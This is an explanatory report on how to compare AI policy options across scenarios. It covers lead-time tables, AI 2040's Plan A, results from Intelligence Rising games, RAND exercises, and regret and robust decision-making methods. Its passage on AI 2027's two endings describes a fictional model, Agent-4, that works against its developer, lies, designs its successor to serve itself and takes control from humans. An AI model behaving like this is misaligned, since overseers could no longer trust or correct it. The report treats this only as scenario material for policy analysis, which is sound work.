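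The team also applied the test to liability, the subject of one of the ministry's two drafts. They used the point in *AI 2027* where the leading American company is using an AI system to speed up its research 50-fold and doesn't know whether the system shares its goals. A Chinese competitor is two months behind, so the company would lose its lead by stopping, but it may lose control of the system if it continues. A liability law might have prevented some risky products earlier, but the team could not see how it would help with this choice.

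The AI Futures Project accepts that liability may still work well if the main danger is criminals misusing AI, because courts and companies would still exist afterwards. It also accepts that a modest law need not solve the whole problem. For such laws, it suggests looking for a scenario in which the law makes a difference, then asking how likely that scenario is and how much the writer had to change the original story to produce it.

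The team itself says that being able to write a plausible success story is a low bar. It compares the story to a builder's blueprint, which a client should demand but which isn't enough reason to hire the builder. A story follows one path, and it is awkward to write that something happens "with 38% probability". People also tend to think an event more likely once they have imagined it in detail. When designers compare policies, the story is therefore most useful for finding missing steps and wrong dates. They can then correct the table of lead times and test it in other worlds.

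### How AI 2040 schedules policy against capability

The AI Futures Project published the finished scenario in July 2026 as *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A". It is a recommendation, not a forecast. In the story, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best people at everything, from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* assumes that the US government follows its advice, but tries to show everyone else behaving believably.

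*AI 2040* also sketches what happens if the United States races instead. The two versions split in 2029, and Hamamoto's summary gives enough dates to compare their timelines.

| Year | Policy under Plan A | AI under Plan A | AI in the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Congress passes an AI Transparency Act, which changes little | AI agents work alongside people | Same as Plan A |
| 2028 | AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election | Data centres under construction cost twice the US military budget | Same as Plan A |
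| 2029 | The US and China agree to declare their chips, admit inspectors and pause training | Existing models keep running | Companies keep training new models |
| 2030 | Research restarts in the open, under shared rules | Companies improve AI up to the level of top human experts over five years | Automated coder early in the year, AI better than top experts late in the year |
| 2031 | Shared rules continue | Progress continues under the rules | Superintelligence early in the year |
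| 2035 | Governments pause capability growth | AI matches or beats top experts in every field | |
| 2040 | Regulators loosen the limits | A careful move to superintelligence begins | |

Until 2029, the law hardly affects AI. After that, governments decide how fast AI may improve. Alexander describes a ceiling on capability that both countries raise together, at the same rate. AI reaches the level of top experts about five years later than it would in the race, and the extra years are meant for research on keeping it under control.

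The agreement starts before all the verification technology is in place. In the first year, companies declare their large purchases and sales of chips, analysts compare the lists, and inspectors visit. All new training stops while technicians fit data centres with devices that can detect it. A total pause is crude, but it is easier to check than a limit on how capable a model may be. The pause is an interim measure, like the executive order in the invented example.

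The deal comes in 2029 because a new president takes office after the 2028 election. That leaves about a year before the automated coder would have arrived. Kokotajlo expects faster progress. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he gave the end of 2028 as his median date for fully automated AI research (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). If he is right, there is an even chance that AI research will already be fully automated when the talks in Plan A begin. The scenario therefore covers one column of the table, the world where automation comes in 2030. That was the median date of Thomas Larsen, who led the project.

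Kokotajlo also told Lawfare that almost nothing important happens in the story until the deal with China, and that he might have done better to put serious domestic regulation first. He thinks Congress could pass it more easily, and that China would be more likely to agree to a deal if the United States already had its own rules. A domestic law also doesn't need a foreign government's consent.

Within a month of publication, his team had proposed several such rules, which Hamamoto lists. One would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Legislators would not have to update this rule as capability grows, because it sets a delay rather than a capability level. It would help only if nine months were long enough to find out whether a model is dangerous.

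*AI 2040*'s authors do not expect governments to follow Plan A. Hamamoto reports that they put its chances at 3 to 15%, while Rodriguez and Cox report 5 to 20% for Plan A or something like it. *AI 2040* can help a reader understand what an agreement would require and by when, but it can't show how the same agreement would fare if AI advanced faster, because it includes only one version of Plan A. *Additional Research for Plan A*, a list of follow-up projects, asks for scenarios that change Plan A's assumptions. An obvious one would keep the 2029 deal and move the automated coder to 2028.

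### When the two timelines affect each other

The procedure so far treats each date as fixed, but an early rule can slow AI development. Suppose the executive order in the invented example makes developers work at 80% of their normal speed from month 6. In the fast world, they have four months of work left at normal speed, which takes five at the reduced speed, so the capability arrives in month 11 instead of month 10. In the slow world, they have 24 months of work left, which takes 30, so the capability arrives in month 36. The statute then comes 13 months after the capability in the fast world and 12 months before it in the slow world.

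The same order gains one month in the fast world and six in the slow one. For the statute to arrive on time in the fast world, the order would have to slow developers to 22% of their normal speed, so that four months of work took 18, which is close to a pause. A government that hopes to gain time for a slow law with a mild early rule should first check whether the rule would slow developers enough.

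A rule in one country can also slow AI in another. Kokotajlo argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American companies slows Chinese ones too. Chinese developers would have fewer strong American models to learn from and fewer new methods to copy. An exercise that assumes American law cannot affect Chinese capability would then understate what the law achieves. If he is wrong, the law reduces the United States' lead.

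Nobody knows how much a given rule would slow AI. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objected that limits on large data centres leave researchers free to publish better algorithms, which might eventually produce dangerous AI on modest hardware. Another replied that Plan A includes significant attempts to slow such research. Designers can run an exercise with AI progressing at different speeds, such as 100%, 80% and 50% of normal, and see which results change.

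A rule that slows AI can make later progress faster if it collapses. Kokotajlo points out that companies would keep building computing capacity during a pause, and might restart the race with ten or even a hundred times as much. Plan A would destroy the new data centres if the deal failed. Alexander expects deals to fail sooner or later, and notes that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. An exercise that ends during the pause leaves out this risk, so designers should include a version in which the pause fails.

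Advances in AI capability can also speed up law-making. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election, though it is not on Gallup's latest list of voters' main concerns. It argues that voters will demand regulation once AI disrupts their own lives. In *AI 2040*, a series of alarming advances convinces the US government that the situation is getting out of control.

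Suppose an accident in month 12 of the fast world makes legislators finish the statute in half the remaining time. The statute then takes effect in month 18 instead of month 24, but is still 8 months late. A smaller accident in month 4 would bring it forward to month 14, which is 4 months late. Rushed legislators might also write a worse law, so the designers may want to lower the harm it prevents from 8 units a month to, say, 6.

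These effects bring back the danger of circularity. If the designers decide that an order slows AI by 20%, the extra months are their assumption, not a result of the exercise. They should write the effect down as a rule, apply it to every option that could plausibly have it, and also run the comparison without it. If an option ranks first only with the rule, they should tell the minister that its ranking depends on that one judgement.

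### How quickly a set of scenarios ages

GO-Science published its 2023 scenarios at least 15 months after making them, and replaced them 14 months after that. By then, chatbots had developed into agents that carry out long tasks with little help, and ChatGPT had grown from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that cost far less to train than Western competitors' models, and the US government had shifted its priority from safety to growth.

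Yet GO-Science kept its list of uncertainties almost unchanged. Those uncertainties had dated much less than the scenarios' answers to them, which suggests that a government can update its scenarios often without starting again each time.

The Centre for Future Generations spent eight months on its scenarios, from August 2024 to April 2025. One of its 25 initial parameters was the result of the American presidential election, which became known in November 2024 while the team was still working. The team revised the scenarios as news came in and gave April 2025 as the cut-off date, so readers can tell which later events they need to add themselves.

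Waiting for scenarios can also make the slowest policies late. Suppose the government in the invented example waits eight months for its scenarios before it decides on the statute. The law then takes effect in month 32 instead of 24. In the slow world the capability still arrives in month 30, so the statute is 2 months late instead of 6 months early. A 15-month wait would make it 9 months late. The government could start drafting while the scenario team works, or ask for a one-page version first. The AI Futures Project says that even a one-page scenario is better than none.

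Forecasts of the milestones can change faster than any of this. Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months, and Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. Most teams writing a dated scenario around the earlier forecast could not have finished it before the forecast moved by more than a year.

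The lead-time table shows when such a change matters. In the invented example, the smallest gap between an option and the capability is 4 months, for the executive order in the fast world. Shifting the capability's date by less than 4 months changes the amount of harm but not which options come before the capability. A larger shift could make the order late, and someone should then rerun the comparison. For AI, it is reasonable to check every three months, given how far Kokotajlo's forecast moved in one quarter.

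The scenarios are worth rewriting in full, rather than just redating, when AI has already passed the fastest scenario, when events have settled one of the drivers, or when a government has adopted or repealed a law that the baseline treats differently. If the time between the decision and the end year is shorter than the lead time, the set also needs a later end year. For example, if a statute takes two years and work on it starts in 2029, it would have no effect in a scenario that ends in 2030.

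An exercise is easier to update if its designers keep the milestone dates and lead times in a table outside the stories. The AI Futures Project spent most of a year on *AI 2040* and models the scenario's capability progress in a separate supplement. It was still correcting the scenario and its supplements in late September 2026, so anyone who borrows a date for another exercise should note which version it came from.

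## What can be learned when the players choose the policies themselves?

The lead-time procedure needs a list of policies before the exercise starts, but many tabletop exercises have none because the players invent policies as they go. Suppose an accident happens in the first turn, and the players acting as the government respond by licensing AI developers. The licences become a driver because they shape later turns, and observers will also want to know afterwards whether they were a good idea. GO-Science left new British policy out of its scenarios, but nobody could have left out this dual-role policy beforehand, because the players created it during the session.

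Organisers accept this because players can react in ways a scenario writer would not expect. The ministry's officials might write a story in which developers obey the licensing law, but a player who has to keep an AI company ahead of its rivals may look for a way around the law or offer the government something in return for an exemption. The players acting as the government may then discover that they have no power to stop her.

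### Why one game cannot show that a policy worked

Suppose the government licenses developers during a session and the session ends well. Cooperation among the players may explain both the licences and the good ending, which is the same confounding as in the ten-world example. Running more sessions doesn't remove this confounding as long as the players decide whether to license developers.

Luck also affects how a game ends. Suppose the facilitator rolls a die at the end of each game. Without licences, a 5 or a 6 means disaster, but with licences only a 6 does, so licences halve the risk from 1/3 to 1/6. If someone plays one game of each kind, the chance that disaster happens only in the game without licences is 1/3 × 5/6, or 28%. There is an 11% chance that it happens only in the game with licences, which would make licences look harmful. The other 61% of the time, both games end the same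 way.

### How Intelligence Rising became a structured game

Intelligence Rising, the game about states and companies racing to build advanced AI, has had both a free and a structured form. Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge, and two colleagues from Oxford tried out a first version in July 2017, though *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) dates the game itself to 2018. The game became a structured tabletop game after a five-day design workshop in 2019, and an online version followed in 2020.

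| | Free role play, until 2019 | Structured game, 2020 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | Any the players choose, from presidents to campaigners | Four teams: the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies |
| Turns | Four to eight, each of one or two years | Two years each |
| Policy | Any action the players have time for | Two actions of the team's own invention per turn |
| Technology | The facilitator decides how fast it advances | Teams assign research capacity to a fixed "technology tree" |
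| Results | The facilitator's judgement, sometimes with random numbers | The facilitator's judgement, with dice and a running score for each team's resources |

In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) describe the free version, which they ran more than 30 times with 3 to 70 people. In one game, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the EU. It ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, a universal basic income and a report that someone had built artificial general intelligence. The facilitator decided how technology advanced and what the players' actions achieved, so the unemployment figure, though precise, depended on the facilitator's judgment. Avin and colleagues found it hard to identify patterns across such varied games and expected a more constrained version to make this easier.

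In the structured version, the teams negotiate and then choose their actions without knowing what the others have chosen. They can keep a policy or a research project secret. The facilitator works out the results of all the actions together, using each team's budget and diplomatic, military and cyber power.

The technology tree has two research branches, one for language and one for AI that learns by trial and error. Each has several levels, which a team has to complete in order. The top level is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that builds it usually has to roll dice to find out whether it is safe. New AI products also create problems, such as disinformation, that reduce a score for global stability unless somebody deals with them.

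The two-year turns make the game a poor test of timing. If time horizons double every four months, they grow 64-fold during a single turn, while each government takes two policy actions. The facilitator resolves all actions at the end of the turn, so a voluntary commitment and a statute can take effect at the same moment unless the facilitator rules otherwise.

### What happened in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed 43 games from September 2020 to July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. The three facilitators separately wrote down what they had learned, then sorted their answers into groups in a session led by a researcher who had not facilitated. They identified 12 recurring patterns.

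No team delayed the release of radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitators explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Many of the players already knew about AI risk, and the company teams spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was. Players may take more risks than real executives would, because the game is about to end and nobody has to live with the result. Even so, the ministry should not assume that developers who speak sincerely about safety will stop when a rival is close behind.

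Promises between teams were also unreliable. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or build the technology together, the facilitator privately asked each team whether it was keeping to the agreement, and usually at least one with substantial research capacity was not. Auditing the companies might have exposed this cheating, but teams rarely made it a priority.

The bargaining differed between countries. Players representing the Chinese government and a Chinese company often sat at one table and planned their turns together without being told to. American companies wanted something in return for cooperating, and in quite a few games they agreed to develop autonomous weapons in exchange for resources or favourable policy. A licensing office might face similar offers from a company whose help the defence ministry needs.

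Other findings follow partly from the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that government policy was slow and mostly reactive. But they had designed the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early, and they gave each government only two policy actions per turn. They also found that nationalising AI companies was harder in the United States than in China. But when the American team tried it, the facilitator could require an extra dice roll to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. This finding largely reflects that rule, so the 43 games are weak evidence that the United States would struggle to nationalise its AI companies.

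The rules may still be realistic. Congress might well resist nationalisation, and governments often react late. The designers also made AI advance faster than their own median estimates, partly to make players consider rapid change, and later judged the faster pace more accurate. However, playing by a rule 43 times doesn't test it, so the evidence for it has to come from outside the game.

The facilitators also noticed that games often went better when players paused AI development before reaching the top level. This is encouraging for a policy like Plan A, but the players chose when to pause, and teams that trusted each other enough to agree on a pause may have done well without one.

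American elections, which take place every second turn, come closer to a fair comparison because the facilitator rolls dice to decide the winner. In these games, a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted trust and existing agreements. But the facilitator also considers unrest, the economy and foreign interference, so a change of president may be more common in worlds that are already in trouble. That earlier trouble could explain some of the disruption. If facilitators wrote down the odds before each roll, an analyst could compare games with the same odds, where only chance decided whether the president changed.

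The records are too incomplete for that. Facilitators completed a form on only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the analysis relies on memory. The three facilitators also helped design the game, learned from one another's sessions and co-wrote the study, and they acknowledge these limitations. In 2023, the team added a "policy tree" based on newer research into AI regulation, but the study excludes games that used it.

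A ministry in a mid-sized country would not have a seat in the structured version of Intelligence Rising. In the early free-form games, actors that could neither build advanced AI nor directly govern its developers had few options and rarely changed the outcome. The ministry can use the game to learn about the conditions its law would face, but it would learn little about the law itself.

### What changed in RAND's second turn

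Shamir and colleagues' European exercises centre on national governments. RAND Europe developed them with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. In the first turn, criminals use FlowGPT, a model whose developer the government has publicly backed and funded. In the second, a competing model appears with equivalent capabilities, open weights and few safety constraints.

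The officials playing cabinet members could put pressure on FlowGPT's developer in the first turn. They lost that leverage when criminals had another model to use. Keeping the two models equally capable was good design, because if the second had also been more powerful, a harder crisis could have come from either its greater capability or the government's loss of control over it.

But open weights were not the only change. The competitor had fewer safety constraints, and restricting it would presumably have embarrassed the government less than acting against a company it had funded. The officials had also already played one turn of the crisis and had to deal with the consequences of their earlier decisions. If they acted more boldly in the second turn, any of these differences could explain it.

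Organisers could isolate the effect of open weights by giving one group the original FlowGPT and another group a version with open weights and the same public funding. They would need separate groups because officials can't forget what they learned in the first turn. Holding the safety constraints equal too would remove some of the effect the organisers want to measure. Weaker constraints are partly a consequence of open weights, because users can often remove safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

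The sessions are more useful for finding missing powers and information than for comparing responses. Participants had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. National agencies had not assessed how exposed critical infrastructure was, which made it hard to decide what to protect first. The government could not test FlowGPT independently and had to rely on its developer's account of the risks. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis.

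These findings don't depend on how the story ended, and an official can check them at work the next day by asking whether her government has a list of exposed systems. For the ministry, the second turn shows a gap in both drafts. A licensing office could refuse FlowGPT a licence, but it might have no power over a competitor that criminals download from abroad. Under the liability draft, victims would have to find someone they could sue.

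### Free responses to fixed scenarios in Ottawa

*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a one-day workshop that Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted in Ottawa in March 2025. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives responded to scenarios the organisers gave them, working partly in small groups. The organisers had combined five paths for AI capability, two levels of human control and three possibilities for the number of leading developers, which made 30 combinations. They selected five, favouring extreme scenarios that they thought governments had neglected.

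Each scenario has its own list of policy responses. If AI stalls, governments should strengthen cyber defences and encourage people to use AI. If nobody can control superintelligent AI, the main response is international cooperation beforehand to prevent its development. These lists can give the ministry options it might otherwise have missed, but they can't show which policy is best, because the workshop did not try the same policy in every scenario.

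Participants read a background paper before the workshop, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota adapted the scenario descriptions from it. If the paper already suggested some of the responses, participants' agreement is weaker evidence for those responses than it looks.

The scenarios also contain dual-role policies. Cass-Beggs and da Mota note that AI progress might level off because of technical obstacles or because governments agree to ban more advanced systems. The number of leading developers depends partly on whether governments break companies up or force them to merge. An official testing a ban in a scenario where progress has levelled off would first have to ask whether a ban had caused the plateau.

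### Turning a game into an experiment

Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) argue in *Wargaming for International Relations Research* that scholars can use wargames to study rare events for which other evidence is scarce. To compare policies this way, organisers have to choose the policies themselves. The ministry could tell half the groups that a licensing law is already in force and the other half that a liability law is. The players could not change the law they were given, so it would be a driver for them, though it would remain an option for the ministry.

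This resembles what Elizabeth Bartels, a specialist in policy games, calls an "alternative conditions" game, one of her four types summarised by Gruetzemacher and colleagues. The other three are used to collect experts' ideas about how a problem works, look for new policies, or judge players' decisions against a standard. A game designed to produce new policies needs to leave players free to propose them, so it is usually a bad way to compare two existing drafts.

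The ministry's experiment would have five steps:

1. Give every group the same roles, briefing and AI capabilities.
2. Draw lots to decide which law each group plays under.
3. Script the outside events, such as a model theft in month 6 and an election in month 18, so that they happen in every session.
4. Write the rules for judging results before the first session and apply them in all of them.
5. Have each player write down her decisions, reasons and expectations before the debrief.

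Drawing lots matters because players arrive with different beliefs. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found that participants' advice to the US government depended on how much time they thought it had. Those who believed that the first country to build artificial general intelligence would gain an advantage recommended a more aggressive response. If most of the players with that belief played under the licensing law, licensing might appear to make governments aggressive. With only a few groups, lots can still produce an uneven split, so organisers could ask players about these beliefs beforehand and spread those who share them across the groups before drawing lots.

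The written record has to be made before the debrief because the debrief changes what people remember. In the early Intelligence Rising games, facilitators used the debrief to reveal secrets, such as hidden research projects. A player who has just learned that her rival cheated may sincerely remember suspecting it all along. The debrief is still worth holding because players also used it to say where they disagreed with the facilitator's rulings.

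The ministry would also have to measure an outcome that the rules don't determine. If the rules gave a licence check a 60% chance of catching a dangerous model, the number of models caught would mainly reflect that 60%. The players' choices would be more informative, because the organisers would not have decided them in advance. Players might apply for a licence, hide a training run, move abroad or lobby for an exemption.

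Suppose the ministry runs 12 sessions, six under each law, and the company team hides a training run in five of the licensing sessions but only one of the liability sessions. If the law made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would appear in 37 of the 924 ways to assign the laws by lot, or 4%. The ministry would have reason to suspect that licensing encourages secrecy. It could use this when estimating how many dangerous releases a licence prevents, a question on which it had almost no evidence.

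Fixing so much can hide some of a law's effects. If the theft happens in month 6 whatever the players do, the experiment can't show that one law would have led companies to guard their models better. The ministry could first run a few free games to see how players react, then design the experiment around the reactions that seem to matter most.

### How many sessions are enough?

Most exercises have far fewer than 12 sessions. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario. Suppose organisers ran four sessions, two under a licensing law and two under a liability law, and both licensing sessions went better than both liability sessions. Even if the choice of law made no difference, this result would occur by chance one time in six. Adding more people to each session helps less than it seems. Twenty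 officials who spend a day persuading one another produce one joint result, so their session counts as one observation rather than 20.

Small effects need many more sessions. In the small matrix for AI, licences reduced harm by 8 in the slow, cooperative world. Suppose harm also varies between sessions for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 20. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% level of significance, organisers would need:

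sessions per law = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20 / 8)² = 98

That is 196 sessions in total, which would take almost 18 years at the rate the Intelligence Rising team played its 43 games.

Organisers can reduce the number of sessions they need by making sessions more alike. If scripted events and fixed rules halved the standard deviation to 10, 50 sessions would be enough. Organisers could also make sessions shorter. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say decision games, in which people read a prompt and explain what they would do, take one or two hours and work well online. Running 50 of these is feasible, though they leave less time for bargaining. Some organisers have also begun to use AI systems as players. In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), an AI system played Russia in an Arctic conflict with NATO.

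Having few sessions is less of a problem when the aim is to find out what can go wrong. One session is enough to discover that nobody has the legal power to take a model offline, if the government's lawyers then confirm it, but not to estimate how often that gap would matter.

### Whose behaviour does a game show?

Players may not behave like the people they represent. Intelligence Rising's players were mostly young, well-educated and affluent Europeans and North Americans. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in the UK and none in China, although any remote players could have been elsewhere. Players from the United States and Europe were less comfortable in Chinese roles, and even Americans struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other. The finding that China acted more consistently than the United States to reduce extreme risks therefore mostly reflects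 how Western players imagine China.

Avin and colleagues offer a partial reply, citing work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who asked people to predict the decisions made in real conflicts. Experts and novices both did badly when they only imagined themselves in someone else's position. Groups that took on the roles and interacted were much more accurate. This supports using role play instead of asking one expert to guess. But the researchers could check those predictions against what had happened, and nobody can yet do that for a race to build superintelligence.

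Recruiting people who do the real job is a more direct answer. RAND's European exercises used senior officials, who know how their governments work, although they played ministers instead of themselves. The ministry could ask compliance staff from AI companies to play the companies, and draw lots to divide them between the two laws. These staff might have a reason to make licensing look unworkable, so it would help to include some players with no stake in the result.

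Facilitators can influence the results as much as players do. In Intelligence Rising, facilitators differed over questions such as how to handle a nationalisation or how safe an advanced AI system was. If one facilitator ran all the licensing sessions and another ran all the liability sessions, the ministry could not separate the effect of the law from the effect of the facilitator. Each facilitator should run half the sessions under each law.

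Fixed rules make judging more consistent, but they can repeat one person's mistaken belief in every session. The ministry could therefore have someone else write a second set of rules and apply both to the same recorded moves. If licensing comes out ahead under one set and behind under the other, the ranking depends on the rules, and playing more sessions would not show which ranking is right.

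## How are fixed policy options compared across scenarios?

The ministry can also compare its drafts without players by filling in a table with a row for each policy option and a column for each scenario. The options stay fixed once the exercise begins. The basic rule is to run every option, including "no new policy", in every scenario with the same drivers, start date and outcome measures.

Each part of the rule prevents a particular mistake. If officials tested licensing only in a slow world and liability only in a fast one, they could not tell whether the laws or the worlds caused the difference in results. If they assumed a vote on the licensing draft in 2027 and on the liability draft in 2029, licensing would have two more years to work. If they judged licensing by the number of accidents and liability by the share of victims who get compensation, they could not rank the two. Without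 the row for no new policy, they would learn which draft is better but not whether either is worth passing.

Computer simulations can test each policy option under identical conditions. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) compares rules for how much authority an organisation should give an AI system. It runs each rule on the same simulated paths, with the same information and objectives, so no rule can come out ahead because it faced easier events. The paths are synthetic, so the results describe the model and not any real organisation. Written scenarios are harder to keep identical because writers tend to add new events to each version.

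### Paired branches and the two endings of AI 2027

Paired branches are two stories that share a past and differ in one decision. They form the smallest possible comparison table, with one scenario and two options. The comparison is fair only if every difference after the split follows from that decision.

*AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a race to automate AI research, has two endings that look like paired branches. In October 2027, the public learns that OpenBrain, the fictional American company in the lead, has evidence that its best model, Agent-4, is working against it. A committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In the slowdown ending, it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, and humans stay in control of AI. In the race ending, it votes 6–4 to continue, and humans lose control.

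A reader might conclude that one changed vote saved humanity, but the endings differ in several other ways.

| | Slowdown ending | Race ending |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 | Researchers catch it telling contradictory lies and shut it down | Quick fixes remove the warning signs but not the problem |
| Next model | Less capable, but people can generally follow its reasoning | Agent-4 designs it to serve Agent-4 |
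| China | Diplomats discuss a deal, among other options | China offers large concessions for a pause, and the United States refuses |

Some of these differences follow from the vote. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers because the committee wants to know whether Agent-4 is dangerous, and the researchers help catch it. The vote gives them time, but it can't guarantee that their methods will work. In the slowdown ending, those methods work within weeks.

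Other differences between the endings come from additional decisions. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain loses its lead, and the US President responds by making OpenBrain's five closest American rivals sell it most of their computing power. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. In the race ending, the President could have accepted China's offer even after the committee had voted to continue. An official who wanted to estimate the vote's effect would have to separate it from the effects of both presidential decisions.

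The two endings were also written to answer different questions. The AI Futures Project wrote the race ending first, by asking what was most likely to happen next. It then wrote the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome, starting from "roughly the same premises" and looking for the most likely way for humans to stay in control. The second ending is therefore closer to backcasting. It would have turned out better even if the vote made no difference, because its writers were looking for a good outcome.

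The AI Futures Project does not present the slowdown ending as a recommendation. It disagrees with many of the choices in both endings, though it thinks slowing down was better than racing.

A fairer comparison would need at least four stories, because safety research could succeed or fail after either vote. *AI 2027* tells two of them, a slowdown in which the research succeeds and a race in which it fails. Suppose, for illustration, that humans stay in control only if the research succeeds, and that it succeeds 40% of the time after a vote to slow down and 10% after a vote to continue. Voting to slow down would then raise the chance of staying in control by 30 percentage points. That is a large effect, but the two published endings make it look as if the vote alone decides between safety and disaster.

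Designers should also test the vote at different speeds of AI progress. In the race ending, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, two months after the vote. The AI Futures Project thought progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than in the story. At a fifth of the speed, the two months would become ten, and a committee that voted to continue might have time to reverse its decision.

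*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the AI Futures Project's later variation on *AI 2027*, also changes more than one thing. It gives OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind it, and it changes what happens when OpenBrain tries to shut Agent-4 down. If the story ends differently, a reader can't tell which change was responsible.

Writers comparing policies can avoid most of these problems. They can write the outside events once, copy them into both branches, and ask "what is most likely to happen next?" in each. They can then ask a second writer to make the preferred branch end badly and the other end well. If the second writer can do this without far-fetched events, the decision matters less than it appeared to in the first pair of stories.

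### Regret

With more than two options and one scenario, the ministry needs a way to combine the results. Regret is how much worse an option does in a scenario than the best option for that scenario:

regret = harm under the option − lowest harm under any option in the same scenario

Planners often call a step "low regret" when they only mean that it seems sensible in most futures, as GO-Science does with international collaboration. Applying the exact definition requires a number, or at least a judgement, for every option in every scenario.

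The numbers in the table below are invented. Harm includes accidents and the benefits people lose when a rule delays useful AI, so having no new rule can be the best option in the slow world. The regret for each cell is in brackets.

| Option | Slow world | Steady world | Fast world | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 30 (15) | 35 (0) | 50 (0) | 15 |
| Liability | 20 (5) | 40 (5) | 80 (30) | 30 |
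| No new rule | 15 (0) | 50 (15) | 100 (50) | 50 |

A common method is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is licensing. Its largest regret is 15, in the slow world, where people would be 15 worse off than under the best option. Having no new rule gives the best result in the slow world but a regret of 50 in the fast one.

This assumes that the licensing office opens in time. If the lead-time procedure shows that, in the fast world, the office would open only after the damage was done, licensing would be no better there than having no new rule, and harm would be 100.

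| Option | Slow world | Steady world | Fast world | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing, too late in the fast world | 30 (15) | 35 (0) | 100 (20) | 20 |
| Liability | 20 (5) | 40 (5) | 80 (0) | 5 |
| No new rule | 15 (0) | 50 (15) | 100 (20) | 20 |

Liability now ranks first. The harm under liability is unchanged in every world, but its largest regret has fallen from 30 to 5 because there is no longer a better option in the fast world. A lead time that makes one law late can therefore reverse the ranking even if the text of both laws stays the same.

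The ministry can also work out how much delay would make licensing a worse choice than liability. If the licensing office opens on time, licensing reduces harm in the fast world by 50 units compared with no new rule. Liability becomes the better choice once harm under licensing rises above 65 in that world, which means licensing has lost more than 15 of those 50 units, or 30% of its benefit. Officials therefore need to know whether the office would open early enough to achieve at least 70% of its on-time benefit, but they don't need to predict the exact opening date.

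Other rules for choosing give the same answers in this example. If the ministry compares the worst harm under each option, licensing has the lowest when it is on time (50 against 80 and 100), and liability has the lowest when licensing is late (80 against 100 and 100). The averages across the three worlds also favour licensing in the first table, at 38 to liability's 47, and liability in the second, at 47 to 55. The minister doesn't have to choose between rules that agree, but when they disagree, she should know which one produced the recommendation.

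### Robust decision making

A table with three scenarios can miss the one in which a law fails. RAND's method, robust decision making, uses computers to search many more futures for failures. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) explains that the method does not begin with a best estimate of the future. Lempert and Popper trace it to the early 1990s, when Lempert was studying climate change and Popper was studying eastern Europe's move from communism to market economies. Their colleague Steve Bankes, a computer scientist, was asking how imperfect models could help prepare for the next war instead of the previous one.

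For the ministry, the method would work like this:

1. The officials list the drivers and give each a range instead of a single value. The doubling time might be anywhere from 2 to 12 months, and the lead time for licensing from 12 to 48 months.
2. A computer draws 1,000 combinations of values and calculates the harm under each option in all of them.
3. The officials define failure, for example as a regret above 20.
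4. The computer looks for the conditions that the failures have in common.
5. The officials change the policy to deal with those conditions and run it again in the same 1,000 futures.
6. They compare the policies that remain, including what each one costs.

The fourth step is scenario discovery. Scenario writers usually choose the important drivers at the start, but scenario discovery identifies them from the results. The patient rule induction method, a common algorithm for this, starts with all the futures and repeatedly trims a thin slice from the range of one driver. Each time, it removes the slice that most raises the share of failures among the futures that remain. It ends with a simple description of the remaining futures, such as "doubling time below 5 months and lead time above 24 months".

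Analysts judge such a description by its coverage, which is the share of all failures that it includes, and its density, which is the share of the futures it includes that are failures. Suppose licensing fails in 240 of the 1,000 futures. The description above fits 200 futures, and licensing fails in 180 of them. Its coverage is 180 / 240 = 75% and its density is 180 / 200 = 90%.

A narrower description, with a doubling time below 4 months and a lead time above 30 months, might fit 100 futures, including 96 failures. Its density would be 96% and its coverage 40%. Licensing would almost always fail under those conditions, but an official who relied on this description would overlook most of the failures. There is no correct balance between density and coverage, so the analysts should show her several descriptions and let her choose.

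The officials have now identified a scenario that matters, in which AI advances quickly and the licensing office is slow to open. They could add liability to licensing, since a liability law can take effect before the office opens. Suppose licensing alone fails in 240 futures and costs firms 10 units, while the combination fails in 90 and costs 14. Whether 150 fewer failures are worth another 4 units of cost depends on what the minister values, so a computer can't calculate the answer.

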